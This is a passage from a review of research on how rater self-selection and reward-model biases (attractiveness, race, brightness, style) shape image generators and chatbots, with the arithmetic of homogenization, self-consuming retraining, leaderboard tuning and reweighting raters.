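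Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the predictor and worked out from public records how LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, had made it. One of those records was an unlisted video that they found through an old chat message. As a result, this is one of the few scoring models whose raters and results outsiders can compare. Its ratings came from three groups, all self-selected:

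| Set of ratings | Raters | Images | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis | Users of a photography contest site, 2002–2012 | 255,530 | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 294 AI enthusiasts | 146,372 | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 18 LAION volunteers | 26,730 | 1.5 |

Schuhmann trained the predictor on each image's average rating, so an image with one rating counted as much as an image with 210. The contest site supplied more than 99% of the ratings but only 60% of the images. A rating in the Simulacra set therefore had about 175 times the influence of a contest vote. The 50 most active Simulacra raters gave 87.4% of that set's ratings, so roughly 50 people determined about 30% of the scores the predictor learned from. Schuhmann's own preferences also influenced the predictor, since he chose the mix of datasets according to what he called his "subjective taste".

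Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high-quality images. The table shows seven of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Median score | Images scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 35 of 2,289 |
| Photographs | 5.40 | 15 of 6,685 |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 60 of 30,597 |
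| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 of 6,191 |
| Egyptian Art | 4.65 | 0 of 13,269 |
| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 0 of 13,054 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.29 | 0 of 30,011 |

Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in these scores because Western and Japanese art scored highest. Yet Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, scored lowest. The museum's Greek and Roman department holds many statues and vases, whereas the top 177 works were all paintings, prints, drawings or photographs, apart from one piece of stained glass. The type of object probably explains much of the gap, as Taylor and colleagues partly acknowledge. To isolate the effect of culture, they would need to compare similar works, such as Persian and European paintings of similar scenes. Whatever the reason for the gap, filtering the museum's collection at 6.5 would remove all of its African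 and Islamic art.

They also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western painting. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes had median scores of about 5.9. Abstract paintings had a median of 4.94, and none of the 4,968 abstract works reached 6. Impressionism (5.89) and Realism (5.87) scored above Cubism (5.50) and Pop Art (5.05). The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, but to only one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479.

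Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty. That seems too narrow, because the results fit a preference for pleasant pictures of recognisable scenes at least as well. Impressionist paintings don't look much like photographs, and neither do the Japanese woodblock prints that made up a third of the museum's top 177. The museum's actual photographs had a lower median than its European paintings.

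LAION's selection of web images contains about 1.2 billion that scored at least 4.5, of which about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Captions in this top group mention women more often than chance would predict, and men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims less often. But captions are a weak guide to who is in a picture. Taylor and colleagues point out, for example, that people may not mention that someone is white. The comparison also can't show whether images scored higher because they showed women or because they were the kinds of pictures, such as portraits, whose captions often mention women.

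Overall, the results look more like the taste of contest photographers than that of AI enthusiasts. The Simulacra documentation includes a warning that its raters' feedback would lean "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric", which doesn't suggest a preference for French street scenes. But there are other possible explanations. Contest voters judged each photograph against a theme, and entries on themes such as fear got lower scores, so the predictor may give gloomy pictures lower scores because of the contest's themes. Its training data probably also included few real abstract paintings, so its low scores for them may be poor guesses about unfamiliar material. The three sets of ratings are public, so someone could train a separate predictor on each and compare their scores for the same paintings.

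### Attractive faces

Some biases in scoring models may come from tastes that most people share. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether people judge a picture to be better when the face in it is more attractive. They recruited 51 people through Prolific, which also supplied the participants for HUMAINE and PRISM, and kept 47 after excluding those who withdrew consent or didn't finish the survey. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference". The researchers told them that AI had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs. Participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

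The main test compared only the two real photographs in each set, which were presumably of similar quality. Whether asked to rank by quality or by aesthetic preference, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher (p = 0.0018 and 0.0006, respectively). They rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings. But the result is consistent with the halo effect, a well-established tendency to credit attractive people with other good qualities.

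These participants were paid to take a survey and hadn't sought out an image app. A scoring model could therefore learn the same bias from hired raters, and probably from a random sample of the public too.

Mannering and colleagues used the participants' rankings to simulate how the bias could affect a comparison site. They compared two imaginary generators, one supplying less attractive real photographs and the other more attractive AI faces. The AI faces finished 124 points ahead on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. That lead corresponds to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. When the real faces were slightly more attractive, they led by 12 points. The researchers chose these match-ups to expose a weakness, and they say the result doesn't measure how distorted any existing leaderboard is. Many requests on a real site don't involve faces.

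They then tested the scoring models themselves. Starting from 100 celebrity photographs, they used editing software to strengthen or weaken one of 40 features at a time, such as "young", "chubby" or "attractive". The strength of the "attractive" edit correlated at 0.64 with scores from PickScore and 0.68 with scores from HPSv2.1, a version of the reward model from *Human Preference Score v2*. For both models, this was the strongest correlation of any feature. The correlation for "attractive" was 0.52 with HPSv3 and 0.30 with ImageReward.

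The editing software may also have changed other things, including image quality. On unedited photographs, HPSv3's scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels in each of two datasets, so attractiveness would account for about 12% of the variation in scores.

Mannering and colleagues used two other models as controls. One was CLIP, the image-matching model from which PickScore and HPSv2.1 started, which hadn't learned from human preferences. Attractiveness wasn't among the five features most strongly correlated with CLIP's scores, which suggests that preference data added the bias. The other control was the LAION predictor, which did learn from people's ratings, although the paper says it hadn't learned from human preferences. Attractiveness wasn't among its top five features either, so the correlation between attractiveness and its scores was no higher than about 0.31. Its raters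 were contest photographers and AI enthusiasts, both highly self-selected groups, and they apparently taught it less of this bias than paid raters taught HPSv2.1.

The bias can outweigh the prompt. A generator starts each picture from random noise, and a method called ReNO adjusts that noise step by step to raise a chosen score, without retraining the generator. Mannering and colleagues applied it to the generator PixArt-α, using the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and HPSv2.1 as the score. After 20 steps, the faces' average attractiveness, as rated by another program, had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

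A developer can reduce this bias without knowing where it came from. Mannering and colleagues fitted a simple correction that adjusts each score according to the face's predicted attractiveness. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's scores from 0.33 to 0.09. But the program that predicts attractiveness was trained on particular people's ratings too.

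### Race, sex and skin tone

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used ReNO to look for demographic bias. They searched for starting noise that would turn a neutral prompt such as "photo of a doctor" into a picture of, for example, a Black woman. They then adjusted the noise to raise the picture's score and used a program to classify the person's apparent race before and after. With HPSv2, 89.2% of the pictures that had shown non-white people showed white people afterward, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP.

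The generators may be partly responsible. If they mostly draw white doctors by default, almost any change to carefully chosen noise could bring the white doctors back. But when the researchers adjusted the noise to lower the score, non-white people mostly stayed non-white, so this can't be the whole explanation. HPSv2 and ImageReward also generally gave white people the highest scores in sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or sex, even when the prompt was an unflattering word such as "dishonest".

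Raising the PickScore of generated pictures increased the share that a filter flagged as not safe for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, the largest increase of any model tested. This may reflect what Pick-a-Pic's volunteers asked for and clicked on. Some of them evidently got around the app's ban on obscene images, since earlier research found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. But ImageReward, which learned from paid raters, also raised the rate more for women than for men with one of the generators. The two models with the strongest racial skew also learned from paid raters, so paying raters does not guarantee a model free of demographic bias.

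Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, looked for the same kind of skew in raters' choices and found a strong imbalance in favour of white people, both in Pick-a-Pic and among the paid raters behind HPSv2. Reward models trained on these choices amplified the imbalance. They also built preference datasets with a deliberately altered social make-up and found that this could steer what a video generator produced, so skewed choices can cause skewed output. The imbalance doesn't necessarily show that raters preferred white people, though, because the generators may have drawn white faces with fewer errors.

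*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) shows that audits using generated pictures can also mislead. Xu changed only the skin tone in each picture, making it lighter or darker. On 54 generated faces, the LAION predictor gave clearly higher scores to darker skin. On 210 real photographs, the effect was reversed and less than a sixth as large.

With real photographs, both the LAION predictor and PickScore tended to score the original highest and to give lower scores to versions with lighter or darker skin. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered their scores by a similar amount, so both models seem to have penalised the alteration itself, whatever the skin tone.

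Xu doesn't claim to refute Abdel Magid and colleagues. Lightening someone's skin doesn't change their hair or features, and Abdel Magid and colleagues had rejected skin tone as a stand-in for race, partly because it depends heavily on lighting. But their evidence comes largely from generated pictures, so the size of the racial bias on real photographs is uncertain.

### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

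A score based on average taste can also work against a user who wants something unusual. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a serious flaw in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or gloom. Generators then made one picture from each version of a caption. Given the rewritten caption, a scoring model should score the picture that matches it higher.

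HPSv3 chose the image that matched the request only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. BLIP, the image-matching model on which ImageReward is based, did so 97% of the time, so a program could follow the requests. In a test with edited faces, when the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 chose the angry face over the happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP.

The rewritten captions were artificial, and few people ask for a badly lit picture of an ordinary scene. Guo and colleagues' test on 2,928 real photographs is more persuasive. The photographs had deliberate effects, such as blur or film grain, that the prompts specified. HPSv3 still scored clean AI-generated versions 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

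They also report that about 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would rank tenth of 12 on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. The paintings are weaker evidence than the photographs because their subjects and prompts differed from those of the generators' pictures.

A developer could defend making attractive pictures the default on the grounds that most people want them. Guo and colleagues accept a pleasing default but object when it overrides an explicit request. They add that Google's Nano Banana can produce both conventionally beautiful and deliberately ugly pictures, so developers don't have to choose between them. Their argument is convincing for explicit requests, but it is mainly an argument against using a score that rewards attractiveness on its own, since a developer could combine it with a separate check that the picture matches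 the prompt. The paper's charge of "aesthetic authoritarianism" is harder to support while users can switch to a generator that does what they ask.

### Bright pictures and dim ones

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, found that HPSv2 and PickScore pull a generator in nearly opposite directions. This difference is a reason to look for the causes of scoring models' biases in particular datasets. The researchers studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. For each picture, the generator made 16 versions, a scoring model picked the best and worst, and the researchers used those pairs to tune the generator with DPO. They repeated this with different scoring models and kept everything else the same.

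Tuning with HPSv2 produced bright, vivid, detailed pictures, while tuning with PickScore produced dimmer, plainer ones with muted colours. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid and HPSv2 made them garish, so PickScore worked better for that generator. FLUX.1 Fill produced plainer pictures and benefited more from HPSv2.

Shen and colleagues based this description on looking at examples and didn't measure brightness or detail. Their scores only partly support it. Tuning BrushNet with PickScore lowered its HPSv2 scores below their starting level, as one would expect if the two scoring models reward opposite things. But tuning FLUX.1 Fill with either scoring model raised its scores on both.

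Xu's experiment offers some independent support. When each model chose the best of four versions of a real photograph, HPSv2 chose versions with slightly lighter skin than random selection would, and PickScore chose versions with slightly darker skin. A general preference for bright or dim pictures could produce this result without any preference about skin. Such a preference could also contribute to HPSv2's racial skew, although it wouldn't explain ImageReward's.

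The volunteers and the paid raters saw different pictures, so the difference between HPSv2 and PickScore doesn't show that volunteers like dim pictures and paid raters like bright ones. If the generators in the Pick-a-Pic app tended to produce garish images, for example, its users may have chosen the plainer image in each pair even if their tastes were the same as the paid raters'.

### Raters, instructions and images

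Four of the reward models appear in both the attractive-faces study and Guo and colleagues' test, which allows a rough comparison of their training data:

| Reward model | Raters | What they judged | Correlation with "attractive" edits | Chose the ugly picture when the prompt asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | App volunteers | Personal preference | 0.64 | 85% |
| HPSv2.1 | Paid annotators | Appeal, quality and match to prompt | 0.68 | 57% |
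| HPSv3 | Midjourney users and screened annotators | Appeal, quality and match to prompt | 0.52 | 38% |
| ImageReward | Paid annotators | Match to prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | 0.30 | 76% |

Self-selection doesn't explain these results well. PickScore and HPSv2.1 reward attractive faces about equally, although PickScore learned from volunteers and HPSv2.1 from paid annotators, whom *Human Preference Score v2* describes as average people rather than experts. PickScore did best at recognising a picture that was meant to be ugly. The original Human Preference Score, which learned from Discord users' choices, did nearly as well, at 84%. One plausible reason is that both groups of users had mostly written their own prompts and wanted pictures that matched them.

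Instructions probably matter, but it is hard to say how much. ImageReward, whose annotators judged fidelity rather than personal taste, had the weakest attractiveness bias of the four. Its annotators also described and rated each picture before ranking it, which may have slowed them down. But when Mannering and colleagues varied only the wording, asking for aesthetic preference instead of quality changed the win rates in their simulated contests by about 2 to 4 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in their main analysis (p = 0.028) but seems too small to explain the whole gap between 0.30 and 0.68.

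The annotators' instructions also don't predict every result. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) says that ImageReward emphasizes matching the prompt more than PickScore does, because its annotators rated that directly, but PickScore did better in Guo and colleagues' test. The two also have different base models, BLIP for ImageReward and CLIP for PickScore.

The choice of pictures shown to annotators can pass one group's taste on to the next. *HPSv3* used an aesthetic predictor to check the quality of the real photographs added to its dataset. If low-scoring photographs were left out, annotators never had the chance to prefer them. According to Guo and colleagues, *HPSv3* also trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This removes careless clicks, but also pictures that some people love and others dislike. Recruiting more varied annotators would do little good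 if the developer then discarded their disagreements.

These comparisons are only suggestive, because the models differ in many ways at once. Taylor and colleagues cite the anthropologist Nick Seaver's warning that audits cannot "explain conclusively how that disparate impact came about". Their own history of the LAION predictor goes further than most audits, but it still matches raters to results without testing whether one caused the other. The experiments of Mannering and Cai, which change one suspected cause at a time, show that wording and skewed choices can each create a bias. Neither experiment varied the raters, so neither shows how much of PickScore's bias came from its volunteers.

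## Whether tuning on these choices narrows style

Tuning an image generator on its users' clicks can shift its pictures toward the style those users like. It can also make the pictures more alike, which researchers call homogenization. Either change can happen without the other. The pictures could shift toward an unusual taste and stay varied, or they could all end up in the style that the general public likes most.

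### How a small majority becomes a house style

A smaller β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the original model, means stronger optimization. If training finds the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, the tuned model follows this formula:

tuned probability = original probability × e^(r/β) / Z

Here r is the output's score, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

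Suppose a generator draws glossy and plain pictures equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the glossy ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two scores differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. At β = 1, the tuned generator draws glossy pictures 60% of the time, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1, the score difference is multiplied by ten, so the odds of a glossy picture are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the generator draws glossy pictures 98% of the time.

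Suppose the wider population prefers gloss only 45% of the time. A generator tuned on that population's choices at β = 0.1 would produce glossy pictures about 12% of the time.

| Raters who prefer gloss | Glossy pictures at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (volunteers) | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 45% (wider population) | 45% | 12% | Under 0.1% |

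The skew in the rater pool determines which style becomes dominant, and strong optimization makes the other style rare. A representative pool would correct only the skew, since at β = 0.1 the 45% of people who like gloss would still rarely get it. With strong enough optimization, even a 51–49 split in preferences leads to nearly uniform output.

Under the same formula, if an image scorer gives attractive faces a small bonus, a low β magnifies that bonus just as it magnifies a difference in style.

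The values of β used in practice are hard to compare with those in this table. Reward models use different scales, so a β of 0.1 may have a weak effect with one and a strong effect with another, and developers often stop training before it reaches the best trade-off.

### A taste for the familiar

Preference data could narrow a model's output even if raters had no favourite style, as long as they tended to pick the most typical answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters do tend to pick it, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from the preference dataset HelpSteer, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if an untuned language model gave it a higher probability.

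Zhang and colleagues represent this by adding to the score α times the logarithm of the answer's original probability. In the formula for the tuned model, this raises the original probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, and if one of two equally good jokes was originally twice as likely as the other, it becomes four times as likely as the other. If β is 0.02, with α unchanged, the power is 6 and the same joke becomes 64 times as likely as the other.

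Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which untuned model supplied the probabilities. These are good evidence that α is above zero, but they can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average probability per token (a word or part of one), whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Also, even when answers are matched on correctness, a typical one may be clearer or better organised, and raters who prefer it for that reason aren't biased.

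Zhang and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3, an open language model, from different stages of its training to see when variety disappears. They had each version write poems repeatedly from the same openings and measured how much the poems differed in meaning, on a scale where 100% is the most varied.

| Stage of training | Diversity of poems |
|---|---|
| Before any tuning | 45.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) | 20.8% |
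| After DPO on preference data | 10.8% |

About 70% of the total loss in variety happened when the model learned to imitate example answers. DPO then halved the variety that remained. Some of the early loss may be welcome, because an untuned model often goes off topic, which counts as diversity on this measure.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either less or more varied than its training examples, depending on the model and the dataset. The paper also reviews earlier evidence that preference optimization reduces variety, and reports that the mechanisms behind this reduction persist as the amount of preference data grows.

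Hired annotators rated HelpSteer, and a language model made most of the judgments behind Tülu 3's DPO stage, so neither of Zhang and colleagues' results depended on volunteers. Volunteers who vote quickly might have a stronger preference for familiar text, but the study didn't test this.

Rewording the request recovered much of the lost variety. Verbalized sampling means asking the model for several answers and a probability for each. With this wording, the diversity of Tülu 3's poems stayed at around 30% after every stage of tuning. In another test, a model continued a story that began "Without a goodbye". Asked in the ordinary way, it wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's curt email, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a dance. So tuning had changed what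 the model produced by default more than what it could produce. Many users will never word a request this way, though, so they will still get the less varied output.

### Similar answers from different chatbots

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that users gain little variety by switching between chatbots. They took 100 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested. They measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction.

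When a single model answered the same request more than once, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared whole phrases, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

Jiang and colleagues also found a weakness in reward models that could make outputs more alike. They had 25 people rate each answer. Reward models agreed less with the average human rating when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. A reward model can therefore score one answer higher than another that people like about equally, and strong optimization would then push the generative model toward the higher-scoring answer.

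The headline figures are less alarming than they look, because Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a fairer comparison from the original study's data, pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

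Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the original data and found that 90.2% of answers used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. One idea dominated and many others were rare, so the answers varied little. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a usable sample of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that chatbots had written most of it.

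*Artificial Hivemind* leaves the cause of the similarity open. Volunteers supplied the requests, but the paper can't show that volunteers' votes caused the similarity, because the developers of many of the models don't disclose their preference data.

### Image generators

Studies of image generators connect the loss of variety to optimization more directly. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tuned generators that earn high scores while converging on a single style or on overexposed pictures. It introduces a benchmark, DivGenBench, to measure this convergence, which it attributes to developers optimizing too strongly along the reward model's existing biases. Correcting the direction of the reward signal during tuning preserved more variety.

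*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) used two scorers: the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, trained on judgments from self-selected raters, and HPSv2, trained on judgments from paid raters. It measured variety as the average visual difference between pairs of generated pictures, as estimated by two programs. The paper treats lost variety as a hazard of over-optimizing for any scorer. This fits the formula, in which a low β removes the losing style no matter who chose the winner.

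Some generators produce little variety for reasons that may have nothing to do with raters. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found that SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 [schnell] produced very similar pictures when given the same prompt repeatedly. Both need only a few steps per picture, and the training that makes them this fast may reduce variety. Harrington and colleagues recovered much of the variety by adjusting each picture's starting noise.

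*Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) increased the variety of pictures from several generators without much changing how well they matched their prompts. One of the generators was Qwen-Image, which its developers had tuned with DPO on annotators' choices, so preference tuning may have contributed to the lack of variety in its pictures.

### Retraining on the pictures that users picked

Users' choices can also shape a generator without anyone training a reward model. Midjourney shows four pictures for each prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, so a developer who trains on it is training on users' picks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when developers repeat this over several generations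 of models.

In this model, the generator makes some candidates, a user picks one, and the next generator learns to imitate the picks. The Bradley–Terry formula, extended to more than two options, gives the odds of each pick. If users choose among very many candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r, apart from rescaling. After t rounds the factor is e^(tr), the same as in preference tuning at β = 1/t. Ten rounds are equivalent to tuning at β = 0.1, and the style that 60% of raters prefer reaches 98% of outputs.

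Style narrows more slowly when users choose among fewer candidates. If they see only two pictures at a time, the favoured style's share rises from 50% to 55% in the first round and reaches about 89% after ten.

If a generator is trained only on the outputs users pick, it eventually produces just those with the highest score, so variety survives only among outputs that tie for first place. Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with a program standing in for the users. When the program favoured aeroplanes, they came to dominate the outputs within ten rounds. When it favoured the pictures it could classify most confidently, the balance between classes still became more uneven, even though the program wasn't told to favour any class. Users who pick only for quality could likewise shift a generator's subjects or style unintentionally.

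Adding real pictures in every round can prevent the collapse. When picks made up a third of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced while the average score still rose. Ferbach and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the generator can drift, but it applies only if the share of picks is below one divided by the number of candidates, which is a quarter when users choose among four pictures.

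Later work supports the value of real data, with qualifications. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reviews results showing that variety collapses when developers replace the real data with synthetic data in each round, but can remain stable when they keep the real data and add synthetic data to it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not counteract the choices of people trying to sabotage the generator.

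### When minority tastes survive

Ferbach and colleagues assumed that one set of scores describes all users. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues instead let each pick come from one of two groups with different tastes. They proved that both styles can survive without any real data if the tastes are distinct enough and each group makes enough of the picks. In the ideal case, if a group makes 40% of the picks, its preferred style makes up 40% of the output.

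The number of candidates each user sees also affects how much style narrows. Suppose 60% of users always want gloss and 40% always want plain pictures. If users see very many candidates, all of them can find one they like, and the generator settles at 60% gloss. With four candidates, some users see only the style they dislike and have to pick it, so gloss settles at about 68%. With two, this happens so often that gloss eventually takes over. In this example, a minority style survives only if the share of users who want it, multiplied by the number of candidates, is more than 1. Showing people two outputs at a time, as Pick-a-Pic and Arena do, would be a poor way to collect data for this kind of retraining.

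Falahati and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10 were also less favourable to minorities than the ideal case. They measured variety as entropy, which can be converted into an equivalent number of equally common classes:

| Who made the picks | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.032 | 1.0 |
| Two groups, 30% and 70% | 0.036 | 1.0 |
| Two groups, 40% and 60% | 0.791 | 2.2 |
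| Two groups, 50% each | 1.098 | 3.0 |
| Five groups, 20% each | 1.687 | 5.4 |

A group that made 30% of the picks had almost no lasting effect on variety. If a self-selected pool shrinks a group from 40% to 30%, the loss of variety could therefore be much greater than ten percentage points. However, the groups were programs that each favoured one class, and real tastes overlap more. In a simpler simulation where two groups had similar favourites, the model collapsed toward a compromise between them.

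The models above all assume that users' tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that users gradually come to like what the generator shows them. If the training data contain only users' picks, a style with a large enough early lead can become permanent, because the generator and its users keep reinforcing each other. With enough outside data in each round, the system reaches the same result wherever it starts.

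If tastes drift in this way, early volunteers could have a lasting influence even after the user base broadens. The public might grow used to the volunteers' style, so that a later survey finds people really do like it. But this is a theoretical result, which Wei and colleagues checked with simulated users. No one knows how quickly real people's tastes shift toward a generator's output.

### Tuning to comparison-site voters

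Developers have a reason to please Arena's voters, since a high place on its leaderboard is good publicity. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated how much a developer could gain by training on the site's data. They trained three copies of a small language model on mixtures containing different amounts of that data. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers to 500 Arena prompts against those of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size.

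| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. That is plausible, but a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure improvements in writing that people elsewhere might also enjoy.

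The experiment also doesn't show what the copies learned, and it didn't measure variety. The copies were trained to imitate examples, not tuned on preferences, and they may have benefited from practising on questions like Arena's. Of the December 2024 prompts that Singh and colleagues examined, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

A developer can also optimize for voters without training on their votes, by entering many versions of a model on a leaderboard and keeping the most popular. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

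According to The Decoder, the site disputes that testing several versions automatically gives a developer an advantage, and says it ranks only the publicly released version. The programmer Simon Willison objects that a developer can still use the private scores to choose which version to release.

In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard turned out not to be the one Meta had released. The site said, in a statement quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of the customized model's contests, and The Decoder reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version placed 32nd when the site added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model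 falls behind in benchmark rankings*. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions.

The episode is good evidence that a developer can shape a model's style to suit these voters. It is weaker evidence that the voters have unusual tastes, because a random sample of the public might also favour long, cheerful answers when voting quickly. It provides little evidence about homogenization, since Meta released a model with a different style.

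### Controlling for style

The site had already tried to separate style from substance. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adjusted the rankings for answers' length and formatting, and the order of the models changed. The usual way to do this is to add a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (r_A − r_B) + c × (difference in style)

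The weight c is estimated from the votes. Suppose one model wins 60% of its contests against another, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and its answers are longer by an amount that typically adds 0.30. The remaining gap is 0.11, so we would expect the model to win only about 53% of contests if the answers were equally long.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds. LMArena acknowledges that the analysis is observational and could miss other influences. For example, if positive answers also tend to be better, the adjustment would discount some real quality.

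Style control doesn't correct for self-selection. It removes the voters' average taste for length whether or not the public shares it, so it could make the ranking less representative if most people like longer answers. It also changes only the leaderboard, so a developer who trains on the raw votes will still teach the model whatever style the voters rewarded, unless they make a similar adjustment to the reward model.

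### Other causes of sameness

Models may resemble one another because they learned from largely the same web pages. If most writers compare time to a river, a model that imitates them will too, even before it is tuned on raters' choices. This could explain much of the similarity between different companies' chatbots, but not why Tülu 3's poems became less varied during tuning, since its original web data stayed the same.

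Training models to follow instructions can also reduce variety where taste is irrelevant. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models told to choose at random among equally likely options gave the same option more than 94% of the time. The paper attributes this to instruction training, and it can happen even if no group of raters likes that option.

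Developers also train models on other models' answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest this practice and shared sources of data as possible reasons why different companies' chatbots sound alike. Such training could also spread the effect of raters. If volunteers' votes gave one popular chatbot its cheerful tone, every model trained on that chatbot's answers could pick up the tone, even if its developer collected no votes.

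## Reweighting raters to match a population

A developer whose rater pool overrepresents one group can give each of that group's choices less weight and everyone else's more. Pollsters do this when too few young people answer the phone. Reweighting requires no new votes, but it works only if the raters' recorded traits explain how their tastes differ from the target population's.

### The arithmetic of weighting

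Suppose an image app has a million users, and 1,000 of them rate pictures. Enthusiasts are a small minority of the users but most of the raters, and they like style A much more than casual users do.

| | Share of users | Share of raters | Prefer style A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 20% | 80% | 70% | 0.25 |
| Casual users | 80% | 20% | 30% | 4 |

Style A gets 62% of the raw votes. Post-stratification weights each rater by their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the rater pool. Enthusiasts are 20% of the population and 80% of the raters, so each gets a weight of 0.25. Casual users are 80% of the population and 20% of the raters, so each gets a weight of 4. The weighted share for A is then 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%, the true figure for all users. The Bradley–Terry gap changes from 0.49 in A's favour to 0.49 against it. To train a reward model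 this way, the developer multiplies the loss for each choice by the rater's weight.

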